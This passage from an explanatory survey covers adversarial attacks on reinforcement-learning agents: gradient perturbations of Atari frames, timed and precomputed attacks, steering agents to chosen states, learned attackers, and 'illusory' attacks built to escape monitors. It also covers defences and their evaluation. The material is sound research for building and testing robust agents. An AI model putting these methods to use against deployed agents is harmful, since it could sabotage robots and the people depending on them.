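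An attacker who knows about the second sensor will try to fool both, and some clothes made of printed fabric and aluminium film are already designed to do so. The check is most useful when the second sensor measures something the attacker can't easily change, such as the body's shape. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) told prospective attackers that they would need to consider effects on multiple sensors. Results from such attacks would be better evidence than any calculation that assumes the sensors fail independently.

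People don't vanish, so a system that checks detections over time can alert an operator if its tracker loses someone in the middle of a corridor. This works against a pattern that sometimes fails, or one that the wearer uncovers in view of the camera. It doesn't work against a pattern that hides the wearer from the moment they enter the frame, because there is no earlier detection to compare with.

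## How did the attacks carry over to reinforcement-learning agents?

An attack on a detector succeeds when the detector gives a wrong answer. An agent's answers are actions, and a wrong action matters only if it costs the agent reward. The attacker adds a change $\delta_t$ to the observation $o_t$, and the policy π picks an action from the altered version. The world then moves on from its true state $s_t$, which the attacker hasn't touched:

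$$a_t = \pi(o_t + \delta_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Here $P$ gives the probability of each possible next state. Any loss of reward therefore comes from the agent's poor choice of action. According to *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this harm compounds over an episode, which is a basic difference from attacks on classifiers.

An attacker fools a classifier by raising its loss on the correct label, but nobody has labelled the correct move for every frame of a game. Early researchers solved this by assuming that a trained agent plays well and treating its preferred action as the correct label.

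### Four Atari games

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) used this substitute to apply the fast gradient sign method to agents playing Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Each agent observed the last four frames of its game as greyscale images of 84 by 84 pixels, with brightness values from 0 to 1.

They trained the agents with three algorithms. DQN learns to estimate the return that each action will bring, and the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate. TRPO and A3C instead learn a probability for each action. DQN's fixed choice is a problem for the attacker, because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the same action on top and the gradient is zero. To compute the attack, Huang and colleagues therefore turned the estimates $Q(a)$ into probabilities:

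$$p(a) = \frac{e^{Q(a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(b)}}.$$

If "up" has an estimate of 1.0 and "down" 0.8, the probabilities are 55% and 45%. These probabilities change smoothly with the pixels, so the gradient shows which pixel changes make "down" more likely.

With an ε of 0.001, the attack cut the agent's score by half or more in many cases. That ε is about a quarter of one of the 256 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, so saving the altered frame in that format would erase the attack. The result shows how sensitive the policies were, but an attacker could exploit that sensitivity only by changing numbers inside the agent's software.

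Huang and colleagues also tried limiting the total change instead of the change to each pixel. Four frames contain 28,224 pixel values, so at the same ε the attacker could turn 28 pixels from black to white. This version generally did the most damage. In one Pong frame, the attack drew a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball and lost the point.

Agents trained with any of the three algorithms were vulnerable, and those trained with DQN were the most vulnerable. To test transfer, Huang and colleagues computed the changes on a different agent trained for the same game. The attack was weaker when that agent had been trained with the same algorithm as the victim, and weaker still when it had been trained with a different one, but in most games it still lowered the victim's score considerably. The version that changes a few pixels lost almost none of its effect, perhaps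 because a fake ball looks like a ball to any agent that plays Pong. These attackers did not know the victim's parameters, but they could train their own agents in the same game, whereas someone attacking a robot may not have a copy of its training environment.

Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, independently attacked an A3C agent playing Pong and compared the attack with random noise. Random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel hardly affected the agent, but much smaller gradient sign changes seriously harmed its play. The agent was therefore vulnerable to particular changes in the picture rather than to any disturbance.

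### Attacking an agent while it learns

*Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017) attacked a DQN agent during its training, without access to its network. The attacker first trained a separate agent to lose at Pong. While the victim trained, the attacker trained a replica of the victim's network on the same frames. At each step, the losing agent chose an action, and the attacker used the replica to compute a change to the frame intended to make the victim choose the same action. More than 70% of the changes computed on one network also worked on a second network trained on the same experience.

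The victim's reward soon fell below that of an agent trained without interference and stayed there. The evidence is limited to one game, in which the undisturbed agent won only about 51% of the time after the usual training. Behzadan and Munir measured the victim's reward during the attack, so they did not show whether the agent had learned a bad policy that it would keep on clean frames or was only being misled from one frame to the next.

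### Why a few frames can be enough

A pattern meant to hide a person from a camera has to work in every frame, but an attack on an agent may need to work in only a few frames, because most of the agent's actions have little effect on the result. In Pong, for example, it hardly matters where the paddle moves while the ball is on the other side of the screen.

Kos and Song showed that timing matters by comparing two attacks that changed about the same number of frames. Changing every tenth frame, or about 125 per episode, did little harm. Attacking only when the agent's own estimate of its future return was above a threshold changed about 120 frames per episode and was much more effective.

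A high expected return doesn't always mean that the next action matters, however. When the ball has already passed the opponent's paddle, the agent is about to score whatever it does. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used a more direct measure, the gap between the probabilities of the agent's most and least preferred actions:

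$$c(s_t) = \max_a \pi(a \mid s_t) - \min_a \pi(a \mid s_t).$$

Suppose the agent gives "up" a probability of 35%, "stay" 33% and "down" 32%. The gap between the highest and lowest is only 0.03, so the attacker does nothing. If the probabilities are 95%, 4% and 1%, the gap is 0.94 and the attacker attacks. For DQN agents, Lin and colleagues first converted the value estimates into probabilities, as Huang and colleagues had done.

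In a Pong example, altering the agent's observation at step 25, when the ball was far away, did not affect the score. Altering it at step 84 made the agent move down instead of up and miss the ball.

Lin and colleagues attacked A3C and DQN agents playing Pong, Ms. Pacman, Seaquest, Qbert and Chopper Command. At each chosen step, the attack changed pixels by less than 0.007 to push the agent towards its least preferred action. On average, attacking 25% of the steps reduced the reward as much as attacking all of them, so a monitor that looks for constant tampering would have fewer altered frames to find.

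Testing every possible attack schedule is impractical, since an episode of 100 steps has about $10^{30}$ of them. The gap is only a rule of thumb, because it measures how strongly the agent prefers an action, which may not match how much harm another action would do. Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate a related problem with a small grid. One square is worth +1 and another −1, and the agent has to move right at the same point to reach either. An attack that forces a different move there keeps the agent from both squares. The attacker would do better to leave the agent alone at that point and mislead it later, so finding the most damaging attack requires considering the whole episode.

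Looking ahead can also let an attacker alter the agent's observations at far fewer steps. *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports an attack that needs to alter only one or two. A more general version trains a second agent to decide when to attack and which wrong action to cause.

### Steering an agent to a chosen state

Lin and colleagues also tried to lead the agent to a particular state, which they called an enchanting attack. A robot's attacker might use this to make it hit a certain obstacle. The attack needs a model that predicts future frames of the game from the current frame and a sequence of actions. It then repeats four steps:

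1. The attacker samples 2,000 sequences of actions and predicts where each would lead.
2. The attacker keeps the 400 sequences that end closest to the target, samples new ones similar to them, and after several rounds picks the best.
3. The attacker changes the current frame so that the agent takes the first action of that sequence.
4. The game moves on, and the attacker makes a new plan from the new state, in case the agent did not do as intended.

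For targets fewer than 40 steps away, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the model predicted future frames less accurately. An attacker would face the same difficulty in a busy street, where movement is also hard to predict.

These success rates are hard to interpret. Lin and colleagues chose each target by taking random actions from the starting point, and counted a success if the final picture was close enough to the target picture. They did not report how often an unattacked agent would have ended up equally close. The targets were also not chosen to be harmful, so the test measures how well the attack controls the agent rather than how much damage it can do.

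### Changes computed in advance

An attack on a running agent has to compute its changes to a frame before the next one arrives. An Atari game shows 60 frames per second, which leaves about 16 milliseconds for each. According to *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Peng and colleagues, 2019), the optimisation that Lin and colleagues used is too slow for this.

The gradient sign method is fast enough, but Tekgul and Marchal (2021) point out in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* that the attacker would have to rewrite frames already stored in the agent's memory. The agent's input consists of four frames, and the attacker can compute the change only after the last one has arrived.

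Kos and Song had already found that computing a change at every tenth frame and reusing it for the frames in between worked as well as computing a new one for every frame. Xiao and colleagues computed a single change from the first frames of an episode and applied it to all the later ones. But when Tekgul and Marchal timed this method with full access to the network, the calculation took more than 5 seconds in Pong, and the game would have had to stop until it finished.

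Tekgul and Marchal did the whole calculation before the game. They recorded one episode and kept the states in which the choice of action mattered most. Their program started with no change and went through these states one by one. Whenever the current change failed to alter the agent's action, the program added the smallest extra change that did, then limited the total to ε. It repeated this until one change worked in 95% of the states or it reached a set number of rounds. For a DQN agent playing Pong, the calculation took between about half a minute and two and a half minutes.

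The table gives average scores for DQN agents at an ε of 0.01. In Pong, the score is the agent's points minus the opponent's and ranges from −21 to 21.

| Attack | Pong | Freeway | Time needed during play (Pong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0 | 34.0 | – |
| New gradient sign change at each step | −21.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 ms |
| Precomputed, different for each of the four frames | −21.0 | 2.1 | 0.027 ms |
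| Precomputed, same for every frame | −19.8 | 4.0 | 0.027 ms |

An attacker therefore loses very little by preparing the attack in advance in these games. Random noise of the same size had no significant effect. Simulated walking robots were harder to fool, which took an ε of about 0.2. Tekgul and Marchal attacked the part of these agents that estimates future return, and a lower estimate doesn't necessarily lead to a worse movement.

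An attacker can also prepare one change for each action. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, describes a method of this kind called CopyCAT. For a target action $a^*$, it computes

$$\delta_{a^*} = \arg\max_{\delta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\pi(a^* \mid x + \delta)\big],$$

where the average runs over observations $x$ recorded earlier. This resembles EOT, with an average over situations instead of viewing conditions. During the game, the attacker only has to choose which prepared change to add.

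Researchers now apply such methods to robots. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025) adds one precomputed change, of at most 16 out of 256 brightness steps, to the pictures from a robot's front and wrist cameras. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) optimises a single visible patch against models that turn camera pictures and written instructions into movements. The robots in both papers learned largely from recorded demonstrations, so the weakness is not limited to agents trained by reinforcement learning.

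### Do separately trained agents share weaknesses?

Korkmaz (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, tested whether a change computed for one game would also harm an agent trained on another. Korkmaz took a random state from one game, computed a small change that would alter the agent's action in that state, and then applied the same change to every frame of another episode, either of the same game or of a different one.

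Korkmaz measured the impact as

$$\text{impact} = \frac{\text{normal score} - \text{score under attack}}{\text{normal score} - \text{worst score}},$$

where the worst score is what the agent gets if it always takes the worst action. All the changes were of a size at which random noise did little harm.

| Game played | New change in each state | One change, same game | One change, different game | Random noise |
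|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 64.6% | 76.4% | 49.6% | 7.8% |
| RoadRunner | 82.1% | 96.1% | 81.6% | 2.7% |
| JamesBond | 9.8% | 61.2% | 91.0% | 3.8% |
| CrazyClimber | 75.0% | 98.0% | 99.3% | 5.4% |
| TimePilot | 81.5% | 51.7% | 31.2% | 3.1% |
| Pong | 99.5% | 100% | 94.6% | 4.5% |

In five of the six games, one fixed change to the agent's observations, made from the same game, did more harm than a new change for each state, although the difference in Pong was tiny. A fixed change can keep pushing the agent towards the same action instead of towards different ones. In JamesBond, repeating one action kept the agent from jumping far enough to clear obstacles. In CrazyClimber, the agent got stuck in a place where almost any other action would have freed it.

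Korkmaz concludes that agents trained on different games learn to rely on similar non-robust features, the faint but useful patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs. But the result depends on how the attacker computes the change. The table shows the method that gave more consistent results. With another standard method, changes from a different game had an impact of less than 4% in BankHeist, CrazyClimber and TimePilot, which was no more than random noise had, but above 90% in RoadRunner and Pong. Some agents therefore share weaknesses, but the experiment doesn't establish that agents in general do. All the games came from the same Atari collection, so the result may not extend to robots with different sensors.

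Some of the shared weaknesses remained after adversarial training. Korkmaz computed changes to the observations of ordinary agents and applied them to those of adversarially trained agents. Changes computed in the same game had an impact of 40% in RoadRunner, 76% in BankHeist and 100% in Pong, compared with 2% to 6% for random noise.

### Who can write to the agent's input?

Nearly all these experiments assume that the attacker can alter the observation before it reaches the policy. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (2025) notes that most published attacks therefore need real-time access to the agent. Black-box attacks need this access too. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), the attacker knows nothing about the victim's network and works only from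 recordings of the task done safely, but still reads and replaces the robot's observation at every step.

Xiao and colleagues suggest that an attacker could get this access by infecting the software that processes the camera's pictures, or by altering the pictures while they travel wirelessly between a robot and a separate computer. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (2024) describes a hypothetical attacker who has taken over the battlefield sensors that supply data to an agent directing troops.

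Someone with that much access may have easier options. Tekgul and Marchal remark that an attacker who can rewrite an agent's memory doesn't need adversarial perturbations, and one who has broken into a car's computer could probably send false steering commands directly. Subtly changing the observations is most useful when the attacker can reach the sensor data but not the commands, or wants a failure to look like the agent's own mistake. A robot that sends its pictures over an unprotected radio link, or a system that gathers data from many remote sensors, could give an attacker much more opportunity to change the observations than a camera wired to a computer inside the same machine.

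Xiao and colleagues consider it more realistic for an attacker to change the agent's surroundings, such as the surface of a road, because this requires no access to the agent's software.

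## What is the worst an attacker can do to an agent's observations, and can training prevent it?

An agent that plays well under one attack may still fail under a stronger one, so testing a single attack doesn't establish the worst case. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defines the worst case exactly, using a state-adversarial Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is a formal model of the cycle of states, actions and rewards. In the state-adversarial version, the world is in a true state $s$, and the attacker may show the agent any state $\hat{s}$ from a set $B(s)$. This set is usually small, such as all the readings within a sensor's margin of error. The agent chooses its action based on $\hat{s}$, but the action takes effect in $s$.

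For a fixed policy π, the expected return under the most damaging attack satisfies

$$V(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \; \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\big[R(s, a, s') + \gamma V(s')\big].$$

The term in square brackets is the reward for one step plus the discounted value of the next state $s'$. The sums average this term over the actions the agent might take on seeing $\hat{s}$ and the states that might follow. The attacker shows the agent whichever $\hat{s}$ makes this average lowest. To solve the equation, a program starts with a value of zero for every state and applies the formula repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the values converge.

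### When a coin flip beats the right answer

Suppose a robot makes a single move. It earns a reward of 1 for moving left in state L or right in state R, and 0 otherwise. The attacker knows the robot's policy and can make either state look like the other.

| Policy | Worst reward in L | Worst reward in R |
|---|---|---|
| Left when shown L, right when shown R | 0 | 0 |
| Right when shown L, left when shown R | 0 | 0 |
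| Always left | 1 | 0 |
| Always right | 0 | 1 |
| Coin flip | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first policy is perfect until there is an attacker, and then it earns nothing. All four deterministic policies earn 0 in at least one state. The coin flip earns 0.5 in both states because it doesn't depend on what the attacker shows, and the attacker can't predict how the coin will land.

No policy in this example is best in both states. If the robot moves left with probability $p$ when shown L and $q$ when shown R, its worst rewards are $\min(p, q)$ in L and $1 - \max(p, q)$ in R, which add up to at most 1. "Always left" earns 1 in L and "always right" earns 1 in R, so a policy that was best in both states would need a total of 2. Zhang and colleagues proved the general result with a three-state example. Without an attacker, there is always a deterministic policy that is optimal in every state. Under attack,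 there may be no memoryless policy that is optimal in every state, even among policies that act at random. An operator who knows how often each state occurs can still look for the policy with the best average reward. If L occurs 70% of the time, "always left" earns at least 0.7 on average.

Memory can help more than randomness. Suppose the robot makes many moves, and moving left always leads to state R and moving right always leads to state L. After its first move, a robot that remembers its last move knows the true state whatever the attacker shows it, so it can lose only the first reward.

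*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) showed the same effect in a small grid with one target and several traps. An attacker who could show the agent a neighbouring square instead of the true one repeatedly made it walk into a trap. The agent stored its policy in a table, so a neural network could not have caused the failure. A policy with only eight memory states earned close to the full reward against the same attacker, but the attacker had no chance to adapt to the new policy.

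### Attackers that learn

Finding the best attack on a fixed policy is a reinforcement-learning problem. The attacker observes the true state, and its action is what it shows the agent. When the agent earns a reward $r$, the attacker earns $-r$. Because the agent is part of the attacker's environment, any standard training algorithm can learn the attack without access to the agent's network.

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues trained such an attacker, which later papers call SA-RL. It must choose a new value for every number in the observation. That is manageable for a simulated robot with 11 to 111 sensor readings but very hard for a game image with thousands of pixels.

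*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) presents PA-AD, an attack with two parts. The director learns which wrong action would do the most long-term harm, and the actor uses the agent's gradients to compute a small change to the observation that pushes the agent towards that action. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, so the director has far less to learn than SA-RL does, but the attack requires access to the agent's network.

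The table compares these attackers on simulated robots trained with PPO, a widely used algorithm. The step-by-step attack uses gradients to change the agent's action as much as possible at each step, without accounting for later steps. All attacks on a given robot have the same perturbation budget.

| Robot | No attack | Random noise | Step-by-step attack | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
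| Hopper (one leg) | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant (four legs) | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | −872 | −2,580 |

A learned attacker makes Ant run backwards, which earns a negative reward. The step-by-step attack with the same budget leaves Ant with almost a third of its reward, so a test with only that attack would underestimate the worst case.

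The two learned attackers, SA-RL and PA-AD, differed most in Atari games. In Pong, with a budget of 0.0002 per pixel, PA-AD lowered the agent's score from 21 to −21, the worst possible, while SA-RL lowered it only to 20. The gradient attack by Huang and colleagues lowered it to −10. This budget is about a twentieth of one brightness step, so the changes would be lost if the frame were saved as an ordinary image file.

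### Penalising changes of action

The coin flip was safe because the robot acted in the same way whatever it saw. More generally, an attack can do little harm if it can hardly change what the agent does. Zhang and colleagues turned this into a bound on the loss of return, and Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, corrected its constant:

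$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^{\text{attacked}}) \;\le\; \frac{2 R_{\max}}{(1 - \gamma)^2} \; \mathbb{E}_s \Big[ \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})\big) \Big].$$

Here $J$ is the expected return, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one step, and $D$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between the action probabilities. If an attack changes the probabilities from 90% and 10% to 60% and 40%, $D$ is 0.3.

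The bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the constant is 20,000, but no agent can earn more than 100 in total. The bound therefore says nothing unless the average $D$ is below 0.005. Its main use is to justify a training penalty:

$$\min_\pi \; L_{\text{RL}}(\pi) + \kappa \sum_s \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})\big),$$

where $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the ordinary training loss and κ is the weight of the penalty. For the inner maximum, the program can either search for the worst $\hat{s}$ or compute limits that the network's output can't exceed for any input within the budget.

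Zhang and colleagues compared this penalty with the more obvious method of attacking the agent during training. The table shows DQN agents' scores without and with a gradient attack that changes each pixel by at most one brightness step.

| Game | Ordinary training | Half the training frames attacked | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 / −21 | 10 / −21 | 21 / 21 |
| Freeway | 34 / 0 | 25 / 0 | 30 / 30 |
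| BankHeist | 1,308 / 56 | 1,126 / 9 | 1,235 / 1,232 |

Training on attacked frames helps detectors, but it made these agents worse in normal play and gave them no protection. The same approach did even more damage to Hopper, whose return without an attack fell from 3,168 to 174. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* explains that attacks that are too strong can make the task unsolvable. An agent learns from its own experience, so it then has nothing useful to learn from. Attacks that are too weak teach it little about resisting stronger ones.

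The output limits can also guarantee that no change within the budget would alter a given action. This guarantee held for every action the agent took in the Pong and Freeway test games, so a learned attacker would have failed there too. It held for 98% of actions in BankHeist but only 48% in RoadRunner.

### Training against a learned attacker

The penalty makes the policy less sensitive to changes in its observations, but it doesn't train the agent to recover from a bad position. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues therefore proposed alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), which trains the attacker against a fixed agent, then the agent against a fixed attacker, and repeats.

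Memory and the penalty both contributed. Under the strongest attack in the paper, the Ant agent earned 33 with ATLA alone, 716 when its network also had memory, and 3,765 with the penalty as well. Memory did not help much without ATLA, and that agent earned −513.

Sun and colleagues then attacked the defended agents with PA-AD and trained a new agent, PA-ATLA, against that attack. These are the results for Ant.

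| Training | No attack | Step-by-step attack | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5,687 | 1,759 | −872 | −2,580 |
| Penalty | 4,292 | 4,662 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
| ATLA with memory and penalty | 5,359 | 5,240 | 3,765 | 220 |
| PA-ATLA | 5,469 | 5,328 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

All three defences look nearly perfect under the step-by-step attack. Under SA-RL, the agent trained with the penalty and the ATLA agent both keep more than half of their normal return, but PA-AD pushes the first agent's return below zero and cuts the second's to 220. PA-ATLA does best, but it trained against PA-AD, the attack that lowers its score most in this table. A stronger attacker could lower that score further.

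### Retesting the defences in 2026

In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026), Andam's group tested each defence against 2,328 learned attackers, compared with the 30 to 200 typical of earlier work. They report that the attacker settings that worked best against one defence were often ineffective against another, so a defence can look strong because nobody has tuned an attacker for it. Thorough testing takes a lot of computation, and running all the attackers against one method on one robot took about 1,382 processor-hours.

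In this test, PA-ATLA's return on HalfCheetah fell from 4,294 to 1,934 and ATLA's from 5,401 to 343. WocaR-RL, a 2022 method that trains an extra network to estimate the worst-case return, fell from 5,666 to −89. The test is somewhat unfair to the older methods because it left out the action penalty that each method's inventors had combined with it. With the penalty, WocaR-RL kept a return of 4,397.

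The group also developed new defences. One of them, Advis, estimates the return under attack from games the agent has already played without one. It gives each game a weight:

$$\rho = \prod_t \frac{\pi^{\text{attacked}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

Suppose a game has two moves, each of which the agent makes with 80% probability, and an attack could lower each probability to 40%. The attack halves both probabilities, so the game's weight is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and a return of 100 counts as 25. Training then raises this estimate or narrows the gap between it and the normal return. Advis needs no extra games or second network. With similar batch sizes, it trained in 1.7 hours, compared with 2.2 for the penalty and 4.6 for PA-ATLA.

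The other new family, RaC, lets the operator set the largest acceptable loss, for example 20% of the normal return. Training increases the penalty's weight when the estimated loss is above this limit and reduces the weight when the loss is below it. For each robot, the table compares the best new method with the 2020 penalty. The worst case is the lowest return under any of the learned attackers.

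| Robot | 2020 penalty: no attack | 2020 penalty: worst case | Best new method | No attack | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,903 | 3,796 | RaC-SA | 4,983 | 4,802 |
| Hopper | 3,555 | 1,129 | Advis | 2,600 | 1,569 |
| Walker2d | 6,129 | 401 | RaC-Radial | 5,585 | 4,644 |

The new methods do much better on Walker2d, but on Hopper the agent still loses 40% of its return. RaC also aims to keep losses within a set limit but doesn't guarantee it. With the limit set to 20%, one Hopper agent lost 42% under a single type of attack.

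Two reporting choices make all these figures better than an operator should expect. The researchers trained many agents and reported the one that did best under attack, whereas Zhang's group had reported the median of 21. They also averaged only the middle half of the episodes. An agent that fell over in a fifth of its episodes could therefore still get a high score, and the returns on Walker2d varied widely from one episode to the next.

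### Keeping track of where the agent could be

An agent can also use its memory explicitly, by keeping a list $M$ of all the states it could be in. When it sees $\hat{s}$, it strikes out every state that the attacker could not have shown as $\hat{s}$. It then picks the action with the best worst case among the rest:

$$a = \arg\max_a \; \min_{m \in M \cap B(\hat{s})} Q(m, a),$$

where $Q(m, a)$ is the estimated return of action $a$ in state $m$. After acting, it works out where each remaining state could have led.

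For example, a robot in a corridor has narrowed its position to square 2, 3 or 4, and the attacker can shift its reading by at most one square. If the reading is 5, the true square must be 4, 5 or 6, so the attack has revealed that the robot is in square 4.

*Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026) tested whether the benefit comes from training with this rule or from using it to choose actions afterwards. On two versions of a grid and a simulated cart that balances a pole, most of the protection came from using the rule after training. An agent that used the rule only to collect training experience did about as well under attack as one with standard training. The extra computation at every decision is therefore hard to avoid.

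The rule can also make the agent too cautious when there is no attacker. Suppose moving right is worth 5 in one possible state and −10 in another, while waiting is worth 1 in both. The agent waits as long as it can't rule out the second state, even if that state is very unlikely. Using the method also requires knowing the attacker's budget and, in these tests, exactly how the world responds to each action. Such knowledge is realistic for a grid but much less so for a robot in a street.

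### Removing noise and adding it

A denoiser is a network meant to restore the clean observation before it reaches the policy. It can remove faint patterns that don't belong in a picture, but, as with the filters that protect detectors, an attacker who knows about it can optimise the attack through it. It also can't help if the attacker shows a normal picture of a different state, as in the example with L and R.

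Policy smoothing does the opposite and adds random noise to every observation, which makes a guarantee on the whole return possible. Kumar, Levine and Feizi introduced it in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021). If the noise is strong enough, the attacker's small change makes little difference to the mixture that the agent sees. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent reaches a certain return with the noise but without an attack. Under attack, the probability is at least

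$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{B}{\sigma}\right),$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $B$ limits the size of the attack. Suppose an agent scores at least 15 points in 90% of noisy games. If $B$ equals σ, it still does so in at least 61% of games under any attack within the limit. If $B$ is twice σ, the guarantee drops to 24%. In practice, the operator estimates $p$ from a sample of games, so the guarantee holds with a stated confidence rather than with certainty.

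However, $B$ covers the whole episode, as *Breaking the Barrier* (2024) specifies. It is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Changing every pixel of an 84 by 84 frame by one brightness step gives a $B$ of 0.33, and doing so in 1,000 frames gives about 10. To keep $B/\sigma$ at 1, the noise would then need a standard deviation of about 10 on pixels that range from 0 to 1, which would hide the picture. The guarantee is therefore useful against an attacker who changes a few frames slightly, but not against one who changes every frame by a whole brightness step. Certified defences against patches are similarly limited to small patches.

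Later work has extended the guarantee. *CROP* (2021) also gives a lower bound for a chosen percentile of the return, which is more useful than the average to an operator who worries about the worst runs. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) trains policies whose guarantees hold against larger attacks, and *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) extends certification to agents trained to avoid risk.

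### What robust training costs

Whether robust training is worthwhile depends partly on how often attacks happen. In the 2021 tests, an ordinary HalfCheetah earned 7,117 without an attack and −660 under the strongest one. With the penalty, it earned 3,632 and 3,028. If a fraction $q$ of episodes is under attack, the average returns are equal when

$$7{,}117 - 7{,}777q = 3{,}632 - 604q,$$

which gives $q \approx 0.49$. The ordinary agent therefore earns more on average unless attackers interfere with about half of all episodes. ATLA with memory and the penalty earned 6,157 and 4,806, which lowers the break-even point to 15%. An average is a poor guide if one failure means a crash, however, and an operator might then accept the lower return even if attacks are rare.

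Robustness doesn't always lower an agent's normal return. The penalty raised the normal return of a simulated humanoid from 5,271 to 6,624, and its return under the strongest attack tested in 2020 from 884 to 6,074. But weighting the penalty very heavily pushes the agent towards ignoring its observations, as the coin flip does. At the highest weight tested on Hopper, the normal return was only 1,436.

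A second objection is that the budget describes the wrong kind of change. Korkmaz, in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023), found that adversarially trained Atari agents were less robust than ordinary ones to natural changes in the game's picture, across a wide range of settings. Korkmaz's earlier paper, *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (2021), suggests a possible reason. The smallest changes that fooled adversarially trained agents were concentrated in low frequencies, which are broad, smooth variations across the picture rather than fine detail. Changes in lighting are often broad and smooth too, so training against faint pixel noise may have shifted the agents' weakness to changes that occur without an attacker.

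The weaknesses that remain after adversarial training can also carry over from one game to another. A change that Korkmaz computed on an ordinary agent in CrazyClimber lowered the performance of adversarially trained agents by 55% in RoadRunner and 66% in Pong.

An attacker can also ignore the pixel limit and change what the image shows. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Venkatesh and colleagues point out that such attacks fall outside the limit their defence assumes. These attacks also fall outside the limits of the other defences in this section that assume a small budget.

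### Attacks that fit the expected pattern

Limiting an attack to small pixel changes is meant to keep it from being noticed, but a monitoring program may detect faint noise that a person can't see. *Illusory Attacks* (2022) instead limits the statistical evidence that an attack is happening. The attacker may change an observation a great deal, as long as the sequence of observations looks like one the agent would see without an attack.

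In the example of the robot that makes one move, suppose that L and R are equally common. If the attacker swaps them every time, the robot still sees each state half the time, so no test of its observations can reveal the attack, even though a robot that trusts them gets no reward.

If L occurs in 70% of episodes, swapping every time would show the robot L in only 30%, and an operator would soon notice. The attacker can avoid this by showing L whenever the truth is R, and showing R in three sevenths of the episodes when the truth is L. The robot then sees L in 40% + 30% = 70% of episodes, as usual, but what it sees is false in 60% of all episodes, and its average reward falls from 1 to 0.4. The hidden attack therefore does most of the damage that swapping every time would do.

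Longer episodes make an attack harder to hide, because each observation also has to fit the agent's last action. If a robot turns left and the camera image shifts the wrong way, a monitor can detect the mismatch. The attacker has to keep the false observations consistent until the episode ends. Even then, the operator can detect the attack by measuring rewards separately, for instance by counting the parcels a delivery robot has delivered.

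## Can an agent be attacked by changing the world around it?

An attacker can rarely edit an agent's observations directly, but can often influence them by acting within the agent's view. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) raised this objection to early attacks that altered game frames. A pedestrian, for example, can walk into a self-driving car's view but can't add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear. Gleave and colleagues asked whether an attacker could make an agent fail just by controlling another agent in the same environment, and called the attacking agent's behaviour an adversarial policy.

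### Opponents that win by lying down

The experiments used two-player games between simulated robots. The robots had learned to play by reinforcement learning, training against older versions of their opponents. Each robot observes its own joints and the position of its opponent's joints. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it.

As in the learned attacks on observations, the victim's policy stays fixed and counts as part of the attacker's environment. If the attacker takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the victim takes action $b$ with probability $\pi(b \mid s)$, the chance of reaching the next state $s'$ is

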